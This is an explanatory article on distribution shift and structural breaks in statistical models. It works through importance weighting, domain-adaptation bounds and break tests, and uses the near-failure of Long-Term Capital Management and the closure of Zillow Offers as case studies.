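# Distribution shift and structural breaks: why models fitted to past data fail, with the cases of Long-Term Capital Management and Zillow Offers

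## Models fitted to the past, and two firms that relied on them

Distribution shift is a difference between the data people use to build a statistical model and the cases they later apply it to. When the data form a time series, such as a daily price or a monthly interest rate, and the process that generates them changes at some date, economists call the change a structural break. Both matter because a model's estimates deserve trust only to the extent that new cases resemble the past data it was fitted to.

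Two business failures are common examples. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund (a private investment pool closed to the general public), nearly went bankrupt in September 1998. Zillow, an American company that runs property websites, announced in November 2021 that it would close its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, after paying more for houses than it later expected to get back.

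### Estimating parameters

A model has a form, which its builders choose, and parameters, which are numbers they estimate from past observations, called the training data. Suppose a builder wants to estimate house prices from floor area alone and chooses the form price = a + b × area. The training data are three sales: 100 square meters for $200,000, 150 for $310,000 and 200 for $390,000. No straight line passes through all three points, so the builder uses the line with the smallest total of squared errors, which has a = $15,000 and b = $1,900 per square meter. It misses the three prices by $5,000, $10,000 and $5,000. For a house of 120 square meters, it gives an estimate of $243,000.

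In machine learning, the builder specifies less of the model's form in advance, and a computer adjusts thousands or millions of parameters in small steps until the errors on the training data are low. Low training errors are weak evidence that the model will predict well, because a model with enough parameters can reproduce every past sale price exactly, even those affected by a hurried seller or a mistyped record, and still estimate the next house's price badly.

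### What a held-out test measures

Builders therefore keep some past cases out of the fitting and then compare the model's estimates with them. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the holdout method and advises that the test data should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. A builder who revises the model after looking at the test results has, in effect, begun to fit it to the test data. In the example, a fourth sale, kept out of the fitting, might be a house of 180 square meters that went for $365,000. The line gives $357,000, an error of $8,000.

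Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what such a number can support. The builder observes the empirical error, the average over the n test cases:

empirical error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f is the model, x the inputs for a case (floor area), y the true outcome (the sale price) and ℓ a measure of how far the estimate is from the outcome. The builder wants to know the expected error, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average error over an endless supply of new cases from the same distribution. A distribution specifies which combinations of inputs and outcomes occur and how often.

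Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for reading the first quantity as a measure of the second: the test data must be independent of the model, there must be enough of them, and they must be independent draws from the same distribution (i.i.d.). Prices tend to violate the last condition, since today's price depends on yesterday's. Raschka's *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives time series as the standard case where independence fails.

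If the model will be used next year, "the same distribution" has to cover next year's cases too. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses P for the distribution behind the training data and Q for the distribution behind the later cases. A held-out test on old data is informative about new data if P and Q are equal. If they differ, the old data support no conclusion about the new data without strong assumptions about how P and Q are related. Suppose that buyers start to pay a tenth less for every house. The house of 120 square meters now sells for about $219,000, while the fitted line still predicts $243,000. The error on the old held-out sale is still $8,000, so retesting on the old records would not reveal the change. P and Q can also differ in other ways, which need different remedies. For example, the mix of houses on sale may change while buyers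 pay the same for each house.

A firm can make the test harder by holding out the latest cases instead of a random sample. Zillow does this with the Zestimate, its published estimate of a home's value. *Building the Neural Zestimate* explains that the company compares the estimates with sales from a period after the training data end. Such a test catches changes that had already begun by the test period, but not those that start later.

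### Mean, standard deviation and correlation

A house-price model gives one figure per house. A fund's risk model has a different task, to estimate how widely gains and losses will vary, and three statistics do most of that work. Take two trading positions over four months, with results in millions of dollars:

| Month | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +3 |
| 2 | −1 | +3 |
| 3 | +3 | −1 |
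| 4 | −1 | −1 |

The mean is the ordinary average, here $1 million a month for each position. The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the mean, and is the square root of the average squared distance. Every result in the table is $2 million from the mean, so the standard deviation is $2 million. Correlation measures whether two series move together. To calculate it, we multiply A's distance from its mean by B's in each month, average the four products, and divide by the product of the two standard deviations. The four products are 4, −4, −4 and 4, which average 0, so the correlation is 0. If B had risen and fallen in step with A, the correlation would have been 1, the highest possible value. A correlation of −1 means that the two always move in opposite directions.

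Holding many positions reduces risk less when the positions are more closely correlated. For n positions with the same standard deviation s and the same correlation r between every pair, the standard deviation of the total is s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r)). Ten positions like those in the table have a combined standard deviation of $6.3 million if r is 0, $14.8 million if r is 0.5 and $20 million if r is 1.

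Value-at-risk uses these statistics to estimate the loss that a portfolio has a set probability of not exceeding over a set period. If monthly results follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, only one month in a hundred falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. The ten positions earn $10 million in an average month, so at a correlation of 0 their value-at-risk for 99 months in 100 is about $4.7 million. Raising only the correlation, to 0.5, increases it to about $24.5 million. The accuracy of value-at-risk therefore depends on the estimate of r, which comes from past data.

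### Long-Term Capital Management

LTCM dealt mainly in spreads, the differences between the yields or prices of two similar assets. MacKenzie's *Arbitrage*, a sociologist's study that draws on interviews with the fund's partners, explains the idea with US government bonds. Investors pay a little extra for the most recently issued bond because it is the easiest to resell, and the premium fades once a newer bond replaces it. In a convergence trade on these bonds, a trader buys the slightly older one, borrows and sells the newest, and waits for the two prices to meet. If interest rates rise or fall, the gain on one bond roughly cancels the loss on the other, so the trader is exposed only to the spread.

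Such spreads are tiny. For the bonds just described, they were often less than a tenth of a percentage point in the 1990s. To earn an attractive return from them, a fund needs leverage, which means borrowing so that its assets are many times its own capital. A fund with $4 million of capital and $96 million of borrowed money has a leverage ratio of 25 to 1. A gain of half a percent on its assets increases its capital by 12.5 percent, and a loss of 4 percent wipes out its capital. A trader who is right that two prices will eventually meet can still fail, because lenders can demand more collateral while the spread is wide.

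The fund began trading in February 1994 under John Meriwether, who had led a group of bond traders at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. Its partners included the finance theorists Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes. It held mostly government bonds of the large industrial countries, along with a very large portfolio of derivatives and some pairs of related stocks, and it expected to profit as spreads narrowed. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the official US inquiry by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, puts the fund's leverage at above 25 to 1. In August 1998 Russia devalued the ruble and stopped paying some of its debts, investors moved into the safest assets, and spreads widened in many markets at once. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together fourteen financial firms, which put in about $3.6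 billion and took 90 percent of the fund. The firms had wound down its positions by the end of 1999.

LTCM used a fairly conventional value-at-risk model to estimate how large the losses on its whole portfolio might be. The correlations came from five years of data, and the partners raised them by judgment as a margin of safety. They also raised the standard deviations. MacKenzie reports that for one important spread in the dollar market, they had observed a standard deviation of about 12 basis points a year (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point) and assumed 15. These adjustments fit poorly with the popular picture of traders with blind faith in their equations. Even so, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that the 1998 losses at LTCM and other firms greatly exceeded what had seemed probable from risk models "estimated during more stable periods."

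### Zillow Offers

An iBuyer ("instant buyer") is a company that makes quick cash offers for homes, priced largely by algorithm, and then resells them. Zillow entered this business in 2018. According to the shareholders' complaint, as the US District Court for the Western District of Washington summarized it in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024), Zillow at first based its offers on an algorithm and pricing analysts' input, renovated the houses it bought, and planned to sell them at a profit. It told investors that its experience with pricing algorithms gave it an advantage.

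That experience rested on the Zestimate, which Zillow had published since 2006. It is an automated valuation model, which estimates a home's market value statistically from recorded data such as past sales, tax assessments, floor area and location. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021, its annual report to regulators, gives a median error of 2.65 percent for homes listed for sale and 7.26 percent for homes off the market. Half of the off-market estimates were therefore wrong by more than 7.26 percent, or about $29,000 on a $400,000 house. Zillow was confident enough in the model to begin using the Zestimate as an initial cash offer in February 2021, the trade publication RealTrends reported in *Zillow says they've got a new more accurate Zestimate*.

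In June 2021 Zillow rebuilt the Zestimate as a neural network, a machine-learning model that passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations with many adjustable parameters. The older system used separate models for small regions such as counties, with one step to track local price movements and others to value the individual house. The new system used one model for the whole country. Zillow represented the date of a sale by a long-term trend and a repeating seasonal cycle. The trend spans the training data, so an estimate for a later date depends on the fitted pattern continuing after that data ends.

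Zillow Offers also needed to forecast resale prices, which the Zestimate does not do. The Zestimate estimates what a home is worth now, whereas an iBuyer's profit depends on what the home will sell for after purchase and renovation. A low error on current values is no evidence that a model can forecast those later prices accurately. Zillow concluded that prices six months or more ahead were too hard to forecast, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

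On November 2, 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would wind down Zillow Offers, cut about a quarter of its staff and write down the value of its houses by about $304 million. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Shareholders sued, alleging that the company had misled them about how the business was doing. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to settle for $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, subject to a judge's approval (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*).

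### How much a changed distribution explains

Barton blamed a housing market that had become, or had turned out to be, too hard to predict. Zillow's later account of the Zestimate does not fit this explanation well. Zillow reports that its estimates were about as likely to be above the sale price as below it throughout a period of unprecedented changes in housing activity. This is the company's own assessment, and it concerns homes in general, which may differ from the homes Zillow bought. The shareholders alleged that managers had added to the algorithm's prices in order to buy faster. There is a similar disagreement over LTCM. Russia's default did change how investors behaved, but MacKenzie argues that much of the damage came from other traders who had copied the fund's positions and were selling them at the same time.

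For each firm, we need to estimate how much of the loss came from a changed distribution and how much came from people's decisions in using the model. We attribute a loss to the changed distribution to the extent that the firm would have avoided it if the old patterns had continued, and to people's decisions to the extent that less borrowing, lower offers or slower buying would have prevented it, given the same model and the same turn in the market. The same loss can count toward both, so the two shares need not add up to the total. For example, a shift that ruins a fund with leverage of 25 to 1 may cause an unleveraged one only a month of losses.

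## Distribution shift: what can change between training and use

The joint distribution of homes' recorded facts, x, and sale prices, y, splits into factors in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Here p(x) describes which homes come up for sale, and p(y | x) describes the prices at which homes with features x sell. Likewise, p(y) describes how common each sale price is, and p(x | y) describes the features of homes that sell at price y.

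In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. For example, more large houses come up for sale, but buyers pay as much as before for a house of a given size. In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, as when buyers pay a different amount than before for a home with the same recorded facts.

Label shift fits house prices poorly, because a home's features influence its price rather than the reverse. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) recommends the factorization P(y)P(x|y) for problems where the outcome y causes the inputs x. Suppose a surveyor uses ceiling stains to judge whether a roof leaks. One roof in ten leaks, and stains appear under 80 percent of leaking roofs and 10 percent of sound ones. Then 17 percent of houses have stains, and 47 percent of those have a leak. After a stormy winter, three roofs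 in ten leak, but the stain rates under leaking and sound roofs stay the same. Now 31 percent of houses have stains, and 77 percent of those have a leak.

The probability that a stained house has a leaking roof has changed. This is a change in p(y | x), so this label shift is also a concept shift in the broad sense. The narrower term is useful because a stable p(x | y) makes a correction possible. A surveyor who knows the 80 and 10 percent figures can calculate from the 31 percent of houses with stains that 30 percent of roofs leak, without inspecting any roofs.

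A surveyor who assumed covariate shift would instead conclude from the same stains that more stained houses have come up for inspection, that 47 percent of them have a leak, as before, and that only about 16 percent of all roofs leak. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), the surveyor cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift using data alone. The surveyor also has to know something about the weather or inspect some roofs directly.

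### Reweighting old sales

Suppose a valuation model errs by 2 percent on standard homes and by 10 percent on unusual ones. If 90 percent of homes are standard, its average error is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 percent. If the mix changes to half and half, the average error rises to 6 percent, even though prices haven't changed and the model is as accurate as before on each kind of home.

A firm that knows the new mix can predict this increase from its old sales. It gives each old sale a weight, the ratio of the new to the old probability of such a home:

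w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The method, importance weighting, follows from multiplying and dividing by p_old(x). With ℓ for the error on a case, and sums over all combinations of x and y:

new average error = Σ p_new(x) × p(y | x) × ℓ

= Σ p_old(x) × p(y | x) × w(x) × ℓ

= the average of w(x) × ℓ over old cases

The first line assumes covariate shift because it uses the old p(y | x) for the new cases. In the example, a standard home has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and an unusual one has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 × 10 = 6 percent, the correct figure. The firm needs to know which homes are now for sale, but not what they sell for.

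The same weights can be used to fit the model. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved that this ratio is the best weight in large samples when the form of the model is wrong. If prices rise with floor area along a curve and the modeller fits a straight line, the line will be accurate only for some sizes, and the weights shift its accuracy towards the sizes now on sale. If the form is right, ordinary fitting approaches the true relation as data accumulate, and weights only add noise.

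The noise can be severe. Among 1,000 old sales in the example, the 100 unusual homes carry half of the total weight. A common measure of how much information remains after weighting is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. By this measure, the weighted sample is worth 360 equally weighted sales. If only 10 of the 1,000 homes had been unusual, each would have a weight of 50, and the sample would be worth about 40.

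*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a common compromise of raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the 100 unusual homes carry a quarter of the weight instead of half. This reduces the noise but corrects only part of the shift. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on things the builder does not know, such as how wrong the model's form is.

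Weighting fails for homes that the old data lack. Suppose a tenth of the new homes are houseboats and the firm has never recorded the sale of one. The formula then requires division by zero, and there is no old sale to give more weight to, so the weighted average describes only the other nine tenths of the market. Importance weighting therefore requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case that can occur in the new data could also have occurred in the old. Where the old probability is tiny but not zero, the weights can grow without limit. Much of the existing theory avoids this problem by assuming that the weights have an upper limit or that the builder knows them exactly, as *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out.

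### Why weights cannot correct a concept shift

Now suppose the mix stays at 90 to 10, but buyers start paying a fifth less for every home. The model's only input, x, is whether a home is standard. Standard homes used to sell for $300,000 on average and now sell for $240,000. Since w(x) depends only on x, every old sale of a standard home gets the same weight. Whatever that weight is, the weighted average of those sales is still $300,000, which is 25 percent too high. Weights that also depended on price could lower the average, but the firm would have to know the new prices to choose them.

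Reweighting can even make a good model useless. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed this with two constructed cases in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. With one choice of their numbers, the inputs in the old data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 for inputs between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 for all others. The model predicts 1 below a single cutoff and 0 above it. The best cutoff for the old data is 0.7, which gives wrong predictions only for inputs above 0.9.

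All the new inputs lie above 0.9. If their outcome is still 1, the original model gets every new case wrong, while a reweighted model, fitted to the old cases above 0.9, gets every one right. If their outcome has changed to 0, the results are reversed. The old records and the new inputs are the same in both cases, so a builder who has only these cannot know whether to reweight.

### An upper limit on the new error

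The best-known general result on this problem is a bound, an upper limit on how badly a model can do on new data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a home will sell within 30 days. The error is the share of wrong predictions:

new error ≤ old error + ½d + λ

The divergence, d, measures how different the old and new inputs are. Any two models of the form the builder has chosen disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair of models. It is 0 if the old and new inputs have the same distribution, and at most 2.

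A builder can estimate the divergence without knowing any new outcomes by training a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) gives half the divergence as 2a − 1, where a is the average of the second model's accuracies on old and new inputs. An average of 50 percent, no better than a coin toss, gives 0, and 80 percent gives 0.6. For finite samples, the bound also includes a margin that shrinks as the samples grow.

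The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old error and new error of any model the builder could have chosen. It is small if a single model can do well on both sets of data, and large if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed so much that no single model can.

The proof compares the model in use with this best joint model. On the new cases, the model's error is at most the joint model's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most ½d higher than on the old cases. On the old cases, the two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their old errors. Combining these limits gives the bound.

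To calculate λ, a firm needs outcomes for new cases. If it has enough of them, it can measure its model's error on new cases directly and has little use for the bound. Otherwise, it must assume that λ is small. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) reviewed 25 bounds of this general type in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* and found that 22 contain a term that cannot be estimated without new outcomes. They add that calculating an upper limit for λ is equivalent to solving the original problem.

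λ is still needed under covariate shift, even though p(y | x) is then the same in both sets of data. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* includes an example that shows this, adapted here to a street of houses. The old data cover only the odd-numbered houses, none of which sold within a month. The new cases are the even-numbered houses, all of which do. No house has changed, so covariate shift holds. The two groups are spread evenly along the street, so there is almost no divergence between them when it is measured with models that only divide the street at one point. Yet such a model, fitted to the odd-numbered houses, is wrong about practically every even-numbered one. Covariate shift doesn't help here because no house appears in both groups. Detailed property records have a similar problem, since hardly any two homes have exactly the same x. Assuming that p(y | x) is unchanged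 is therefore a weak assumption unless similar homes also sell in similar ways.

The bound is often too loose to be useful. If the old error is 5 percent, half the divergence is 0.6 and λ is 4 percent, the new error could be as high as 69 percent. The divergence depends on the pair of models that gives the largest gap, even if neither resembles the model in use. It also includes differences between the old and new data that don't affect the outcome. If newer listings have sharper photographs and the models can use sharpness, half the divergence could be close to 1. The bound would then allow an error of 100 percent, even if sharpness had nothing to do with how fast homes sell.

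Breitholtz and Johansson calculated four later bounds for neural networks on two image tasks, one with handwritten digits and one with X-rays, where both covariate shift and overlap held. Even then, all four bounds on the error rate were above 100 percent. Some became informative when they used part of the training data to set a starting point for the network and the rest to calculate the bound.

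Poudel tried a related calculation on 25 years of stock indices, multiplying half the divergence between calm and crisis periods by the change in how common crises were. When the calculation used how common crises later turned out to be, its results had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the models' actual loss of accuracy. An estimate made only from the training data had no significant correlation with the loss, as the difficulty was in predicting how often crises would occur rather than in recognizing them.

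### The pandemic housing market

"COVID broke our models," said Ali Wolf, chief economist of the housing research firm Zonda, in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*. The mix of buyers, the pace of price increases, and the value of a spare room to people who now worked at home all changed at about the same time. The type of shift each change represents depends on which data a model includes.

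If a model does not use the date of sale, rising prices are a concept shift, because the same x now goes with a higher y. If the date is an input, as it is for the Zestimate, p(x) has changed, and the new data do not overlap with the old because every new sale has a later date. Records up to 2020 contain no p(y | x) for a sale in October 2021, so it makes no sense to ask whether p(y | x) is the same as before.

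Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this problem makes the usual measures of concept shift arbitrary wherever the new inputs fall outside the old ones. They propose matching new cases with old ones that are as close as possible and comparing the outcomes within each match. They also give a bound that covers numerical predictions such as prices. But someone still has to decide what counts as close, for example whether a sale in October 2021 has more in common with one from December 2020 or one from October 2020.

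Suppose that buyers who work at home pay $30,000 extra for a spare room, other buyers pay $10,000 extra, and the share who work at home rises from 10 to 40 percent. The average premium rises from $12,000 to $18,000, although neither group has changed what it will pay. This is a concept shift for a model whose only inputs are the features of the home. If the inputs also include whether the buyer works at home, it is a covariate shift, and old sales still give the right premium for each group.

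### Changes in unrecorded variables

The type of a shift therefore depends partly on which variables the firm records. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) make the same point about language models in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. The covariate shift assumption can hold given all the relevant variables but fail given only those the model uses, and reweighting on the recorded variables then gives a biased estimate of the new error. They show that the bias can be large only if the missing variables both help to predict the model's error and differ between the old and new data in ways that the recorded variables do not capture. In the example, working at home meets both conditions, but the color of the buyer's car would probably meet neither.

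*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains that a change in an unrecorded variable can appear as covariate, label or concept shift, depending on what the variable influences. If it affects the outcome only through the inputs, the result is covariate shift. If it directly affects only the outcome, which in turn causes the inputs, the result is label shift. If it directly affects both, all three types can occur at once. Home working, for example, could change both which homes people put up for sale and what buyers pay for them.

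In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, an unrecorded variable had a different average in each of several settings. The outcome rose with the input within every setting, but a line fitted to the pooled data sloped downward. Adding a recorded variable that carried information about the missing one improved predictions in new settings.

Adding a missing input can make a model more accurate under concept shift. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on census records from California to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000. The models were less accurate in Puerto Rico, and much of the drop came from concept shift, especially among educated people in business and similar occupations. The researchers suspected that language was a cause, so they added each person's English proficiency to the inputs. This made all 22 methods they tested more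 accurate in Puerto Rico, but it made no significant difference for models trained in California and used in South Dakota.

A valuation firm would find this harder, since it does not know who will buy an unsold home. It could instead use the share of residents in each neighborhood who work at home. In the example, the average premium is $10,000 plus $20,000 times that share, and a model could learn this from neighborhoods with different shares. But if every neighborhood in the old data had a share between 5 and 15 percent, a neighborhood at 40 percent is outside that range, and the concept shift has become a covariate shift without overlap. The prediction then depends on the relationship staying linear above 15 percent.

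Almost any concept shift can be redescribed as a change in a missing variable. If home workers themselves start paying $40,000 for a spare room, someone can propose another missing variable, such as hours spent at home. The redescription is useful only if the firm can record the variable, its relation to prices is stable, and the old data cover its new values. The firm cannot record, for example, a seller's private knowledge of a damp cellar.

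### When several types occur together

Real shifts usually combine more than one type. Liu and colleagues found that concept shifts were the most common across five economic and traffic datasets, although machine learning research has concentrated on covariate shift. But in the task of predicting who had public health insurance in New York, the change between 2010 and 2017 was mainly in the inputs.

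One response is to model covariate shift and label shift together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies shifts equivalent to a covariate shift followed by a label shift, for which the weight is the product of a function of x and a function of y. This includes each type as a special case but excludes many other possible changes.

Another is to measure how much each type contributes to the loss of accuracy. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by comparing old and new errors on a shared mix of inputs, one that gives most weight to cases common in both sets of data. Take the valuation model again, and suppose that the mix changes from 90/10 to 50/50 while its error rises from 2 to 5 percent on standard homes and from 10 to 12 percent on unusual ones. The average error rises from 2.8 to 8.5 percent, or by 5.7 points.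 Their formula gives a shared mix of about 79 percent standard and 21 percent unusual homes, and the calculation has three steps:

| Step | Average error before | Average error after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix to shared mix, with old errors | 2.8% | 3.6% | 0.8 points |
| Old errors to new errors, on the shared mix | 3.6% | 6.4% | 2.8 points |
| Shared mix to new mix, with new errors | 6.4% | 8.5% | 2.1 points |

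The changed mix accounts for 2.9 points and the changed relation for 2.8. This split depends on which mix is used to measure the effect of the changed relation, which would be 2.9 points on the old mix and 2.5 on the new. The choice hardly matters in this example, but it matters more when the error has risen much further on one kind of home than on the other.

Classifying the parts of a mixed shift is still useful because they have different remedies. If the first step is large, the firm can reweight its old sales. If the second is large, Cai and colleagues recommend collecting new outcomes or looking for a missing variable. If the third is large, they recommend collecting examples of the kinds of case that used to be rare. Liu and colleagues found that 250 new records from the group with the largest concept shift improved accuracy more than 250 drawn at random from the whole new population.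 On their data, robust training methods, which aim to limit the error under many possible shifts, did no better than ordinary methods.

All of these diagnoses require some new outcomes. An iBuyer learns a house's resale price only after buying, renovating and selling it, and by then the company may have bought many more houses at prices set by the old model.

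## Structural breaks, and how they differ from rare events

A regression with one structural break has one set of coefficients up to date T and another set afterwards:

yₜ = β₁xₜ + eₜ, for t up to T

yₜ = β₂xₜ + eₜ, for t after T

The term eₜ is the part of the outcome that the inputs do not explain. If xₜ is always 1, β is the mean of the series, and the break is a change in that mean. The variance of eₜ (the square of its standard deviation) can break too. In the lecture notes *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) estimates that the variance of the unexplained part of US output growth fell from 14.8 to 4.9 in late 1983. A break in variance need not bias a forecast, but it changes how far the outcome is likely to be from the forecast, and value-at-risk depends on that distance.

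A surprising observation may come from a break, but there are other possible explanations. Suppose a spread averaged 10 basis points for years and is 18 this month:

| Explanation | What has happened | Expected spread next month | Expected spread in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural break | The average moved from 10 to 18 at one date | 18 | 18 |
| Gradual drift | The average has been rising by 0.5 a month and has reached 18 | 18.5 | 30, if the drift continues |
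| Returning regime | The average is 10 in calm periods and 18 in crises. A crisis has a 10% chance of ending each month, and a calm period a 1% chance | 17.2 | About 11 |
| Rare draw | The average is still 10, and this month was unusual | 10 | 10 |

A trader who has bet that the spread will return to 10 loses money in the first two cases, may have to wait many months in the third, and recovers at once in the fourth.

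The returning regime follows a model that the economist James Hamilton introduced in 1989. An unobserved state, such as calm or crisis, sets the parameters, and the state switches at random with fixed probabilities. Hamilton (2005) explains in *Regime-Switching Models* that a permanent break is the special case in which the new state has no chance of ending. In many cases he finds it more natural to assume that the old state can return, because financial crises end and governments can reverse their policies. He also objects to models that treat the date of a break as fixed, because nobody could have known it beforehand. A complete model therefore needs a probability that a change will occur.

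### Testing past data for a break

The Chow test checks for a break at a date chosen in advance. It compares the sum of squared errors from one regression on all the data, SSE, with the sum from separate regressions before and after the date, SSE_split:

F = [(SSE − SSE_split) / k] ÷ [SSE_split / (n − m)]

Here k is the number of coefficients that may change, n the number of observations and m the total number of coefficients in the two regressions. Suppose the spread averaged 10 basis points in the first 20 months and 12 in the next 20, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in each half. The squared errors add up to 290 around a single average of 11, and to 250 around the two separate averages. F is therefore (40/1) ÷ (250/38), or 6.1. If the average had been stable, F would exceed 4.1 only 5 percent of the time, so the analyst concludes that it changed.

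This threshold applies only if the errors are independent, their variance is the same before and after the date, and the analyst chose the date without looking at the series. Sometimes the date comes from an event, such as a change of chairman at the Federal Reserve. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, mention research that compared the Fed's interest-rate policy under different chairmen. They warn that a significant result may still reflect a change at some other date.

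An analyst who picks month 20 because the averages look different on either side of it has in effect tried many dates and kept the best one. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) shows how to allow for this search. The analyst calculates the statistic for every date in a central part of the record, usually the middle 70 percent, and takes the largest value, or supremum. For one coefficient, it must exceed 8.68, according to the corrected tables that Andrews (2003) published under the same title. If the largest value in the example is 6.1, it is no longer enough evidence of a break.

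Andrews's thresholds are valid only if the distribution of the inputs is stable, so the test can indicate a change in the coefficients when only the inputs have shifted. Hansen tested an equation with seven coefficients for forecasting US output growth, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27. Under the standard theory, a stable equation would produce a statistic that large only 0.8 percent of the time. But when he simulated many histories with the real inputs and no break, 10.6 percent of them gave a statistic at least as large. The standard thresholds also produce too many false alarms in small samples, which the simulation largely corrects.

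*Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) extended the search to several breaks. For a given number of breaks, the method finds the dates that minimize the sum of squared errors. In a record of 200 quarters, there are about 2.5 billion ways to place five breaks but only 20,100 possible segments, so a computer can calculate each segment's error once and then find the best combination. To choose the number of breaks, the analyst tests no breaks against one, then one against two, and stops when a test finds no further break. Each test adds a chance of a false alarm, so Boldea and Hall recommend a 1 percent significance level for each test when the analyst allows up to five breaks.

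In practice, each segment usually has to contain at least 15 percent of the record. The test's theory also limits how common extreme errors can be. The 1995 working-paper version requires the average of the errors' fourth power, and of a slightly higher power, to be finite. Some distributions that researchers have proposed for market prices violate this condition, so the theory excludes some of the distributions under which a crisis could be a rare draw.

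With all these tests, the analyst looks for breaks in a sample that has already been collected. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, call such methods "off-line". With five years of monthly data, the record behind LTCM's correlations, the 15 percent rule excludes any break in the last nine months. Hansen points out that the tests have little power near the end of the sample, although this is a critical period for forecasting. He describes another test by Andrews, which compares the errors in the last few observations with those in earlier stretches of the same length. It can detect a recent break, but only after several observations from the new period have arrived. Monitoring data as they arrive requires other methods.

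The date of a break can remain uncertain long afterward. Hansen used two methods to calculate 90 percent confidence intervals for the date of the 1983 fall in the variance of US output growth. One interval covers three quarters of 1983, and the other runs from late 1980 to late 1993. A larger break is also not always easier to detect. Casini and Perron cite simulations in which one version of the supremum test lost nearly all its power as the change in the mean grew.

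### Why a shift in the mean does the most damage to forecasts

In *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry assume that the economy shifts unexpectedly, that the data are inaccurate, and that every model is wrong in unknown ways. But they argue that most of these faults do little systematic harm, and that the main cause of forecast failure is an unforeseen change in the mean, which they call a location shift.

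Suppose growth = 2 + 0.5 × (z − 4) + noise, where z is some influence on growth that averages 4. A forecaster who doesn't know about z forecasts growth of 2 every year. This model is wrong, but its errors average zero because the effects of high and low values of z cancel out. If the coefficient doubles from 0.5 to 1, the errors become larger but still average zero. If the 2 in the equation falls to 1, the forecasts are too high by 1 on average until the forecaster re-estimates the mean. A forecaster who knows z and its coefficient has the same problem, because that model also contains the old mean.

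Leaving out z becomes harmful if its average changes. If that average rises from 4 to 6, average growth rises by 1 and the simple forecasts are persistently too low. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, therefore concentrate on limiting forecast errors after such shifts rather than on finding the correct model.

In the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, Jennifer Castle and Hendry give the example of British productivity. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, kept predicting that productivity growth would return to its earlier rate, but it did not. A method that adjusted quickly to recent data would have cut the typical error by two thirds. A convergence trade similarly depends on a forecast that a spread will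 return to its old average. If the average has moved, the forecast remains wrong, and the wider spread makes the trade look more attractive.

Part of this argument is true by definition. Systematic errors have a nonzero average, so the mean outcome must differ from the mean forecast. The substantive claim is that location shifts are common and that a model's other faults rarely cause systematic errors. The argument is also less relevant to value-at-risk, because it concerns forecasts of an average. A fund can fail because the standard deviations or correlations of its positions have risen, even if their means have not changed.

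### A break or bad luck

Suppose a fund's monthly results follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and each month there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that their standard deviation (volatility) permanently triples. The fund then has a monthly loss of three times the old standard deviation. If volatility has tripled, the loss is only one standard deviation.

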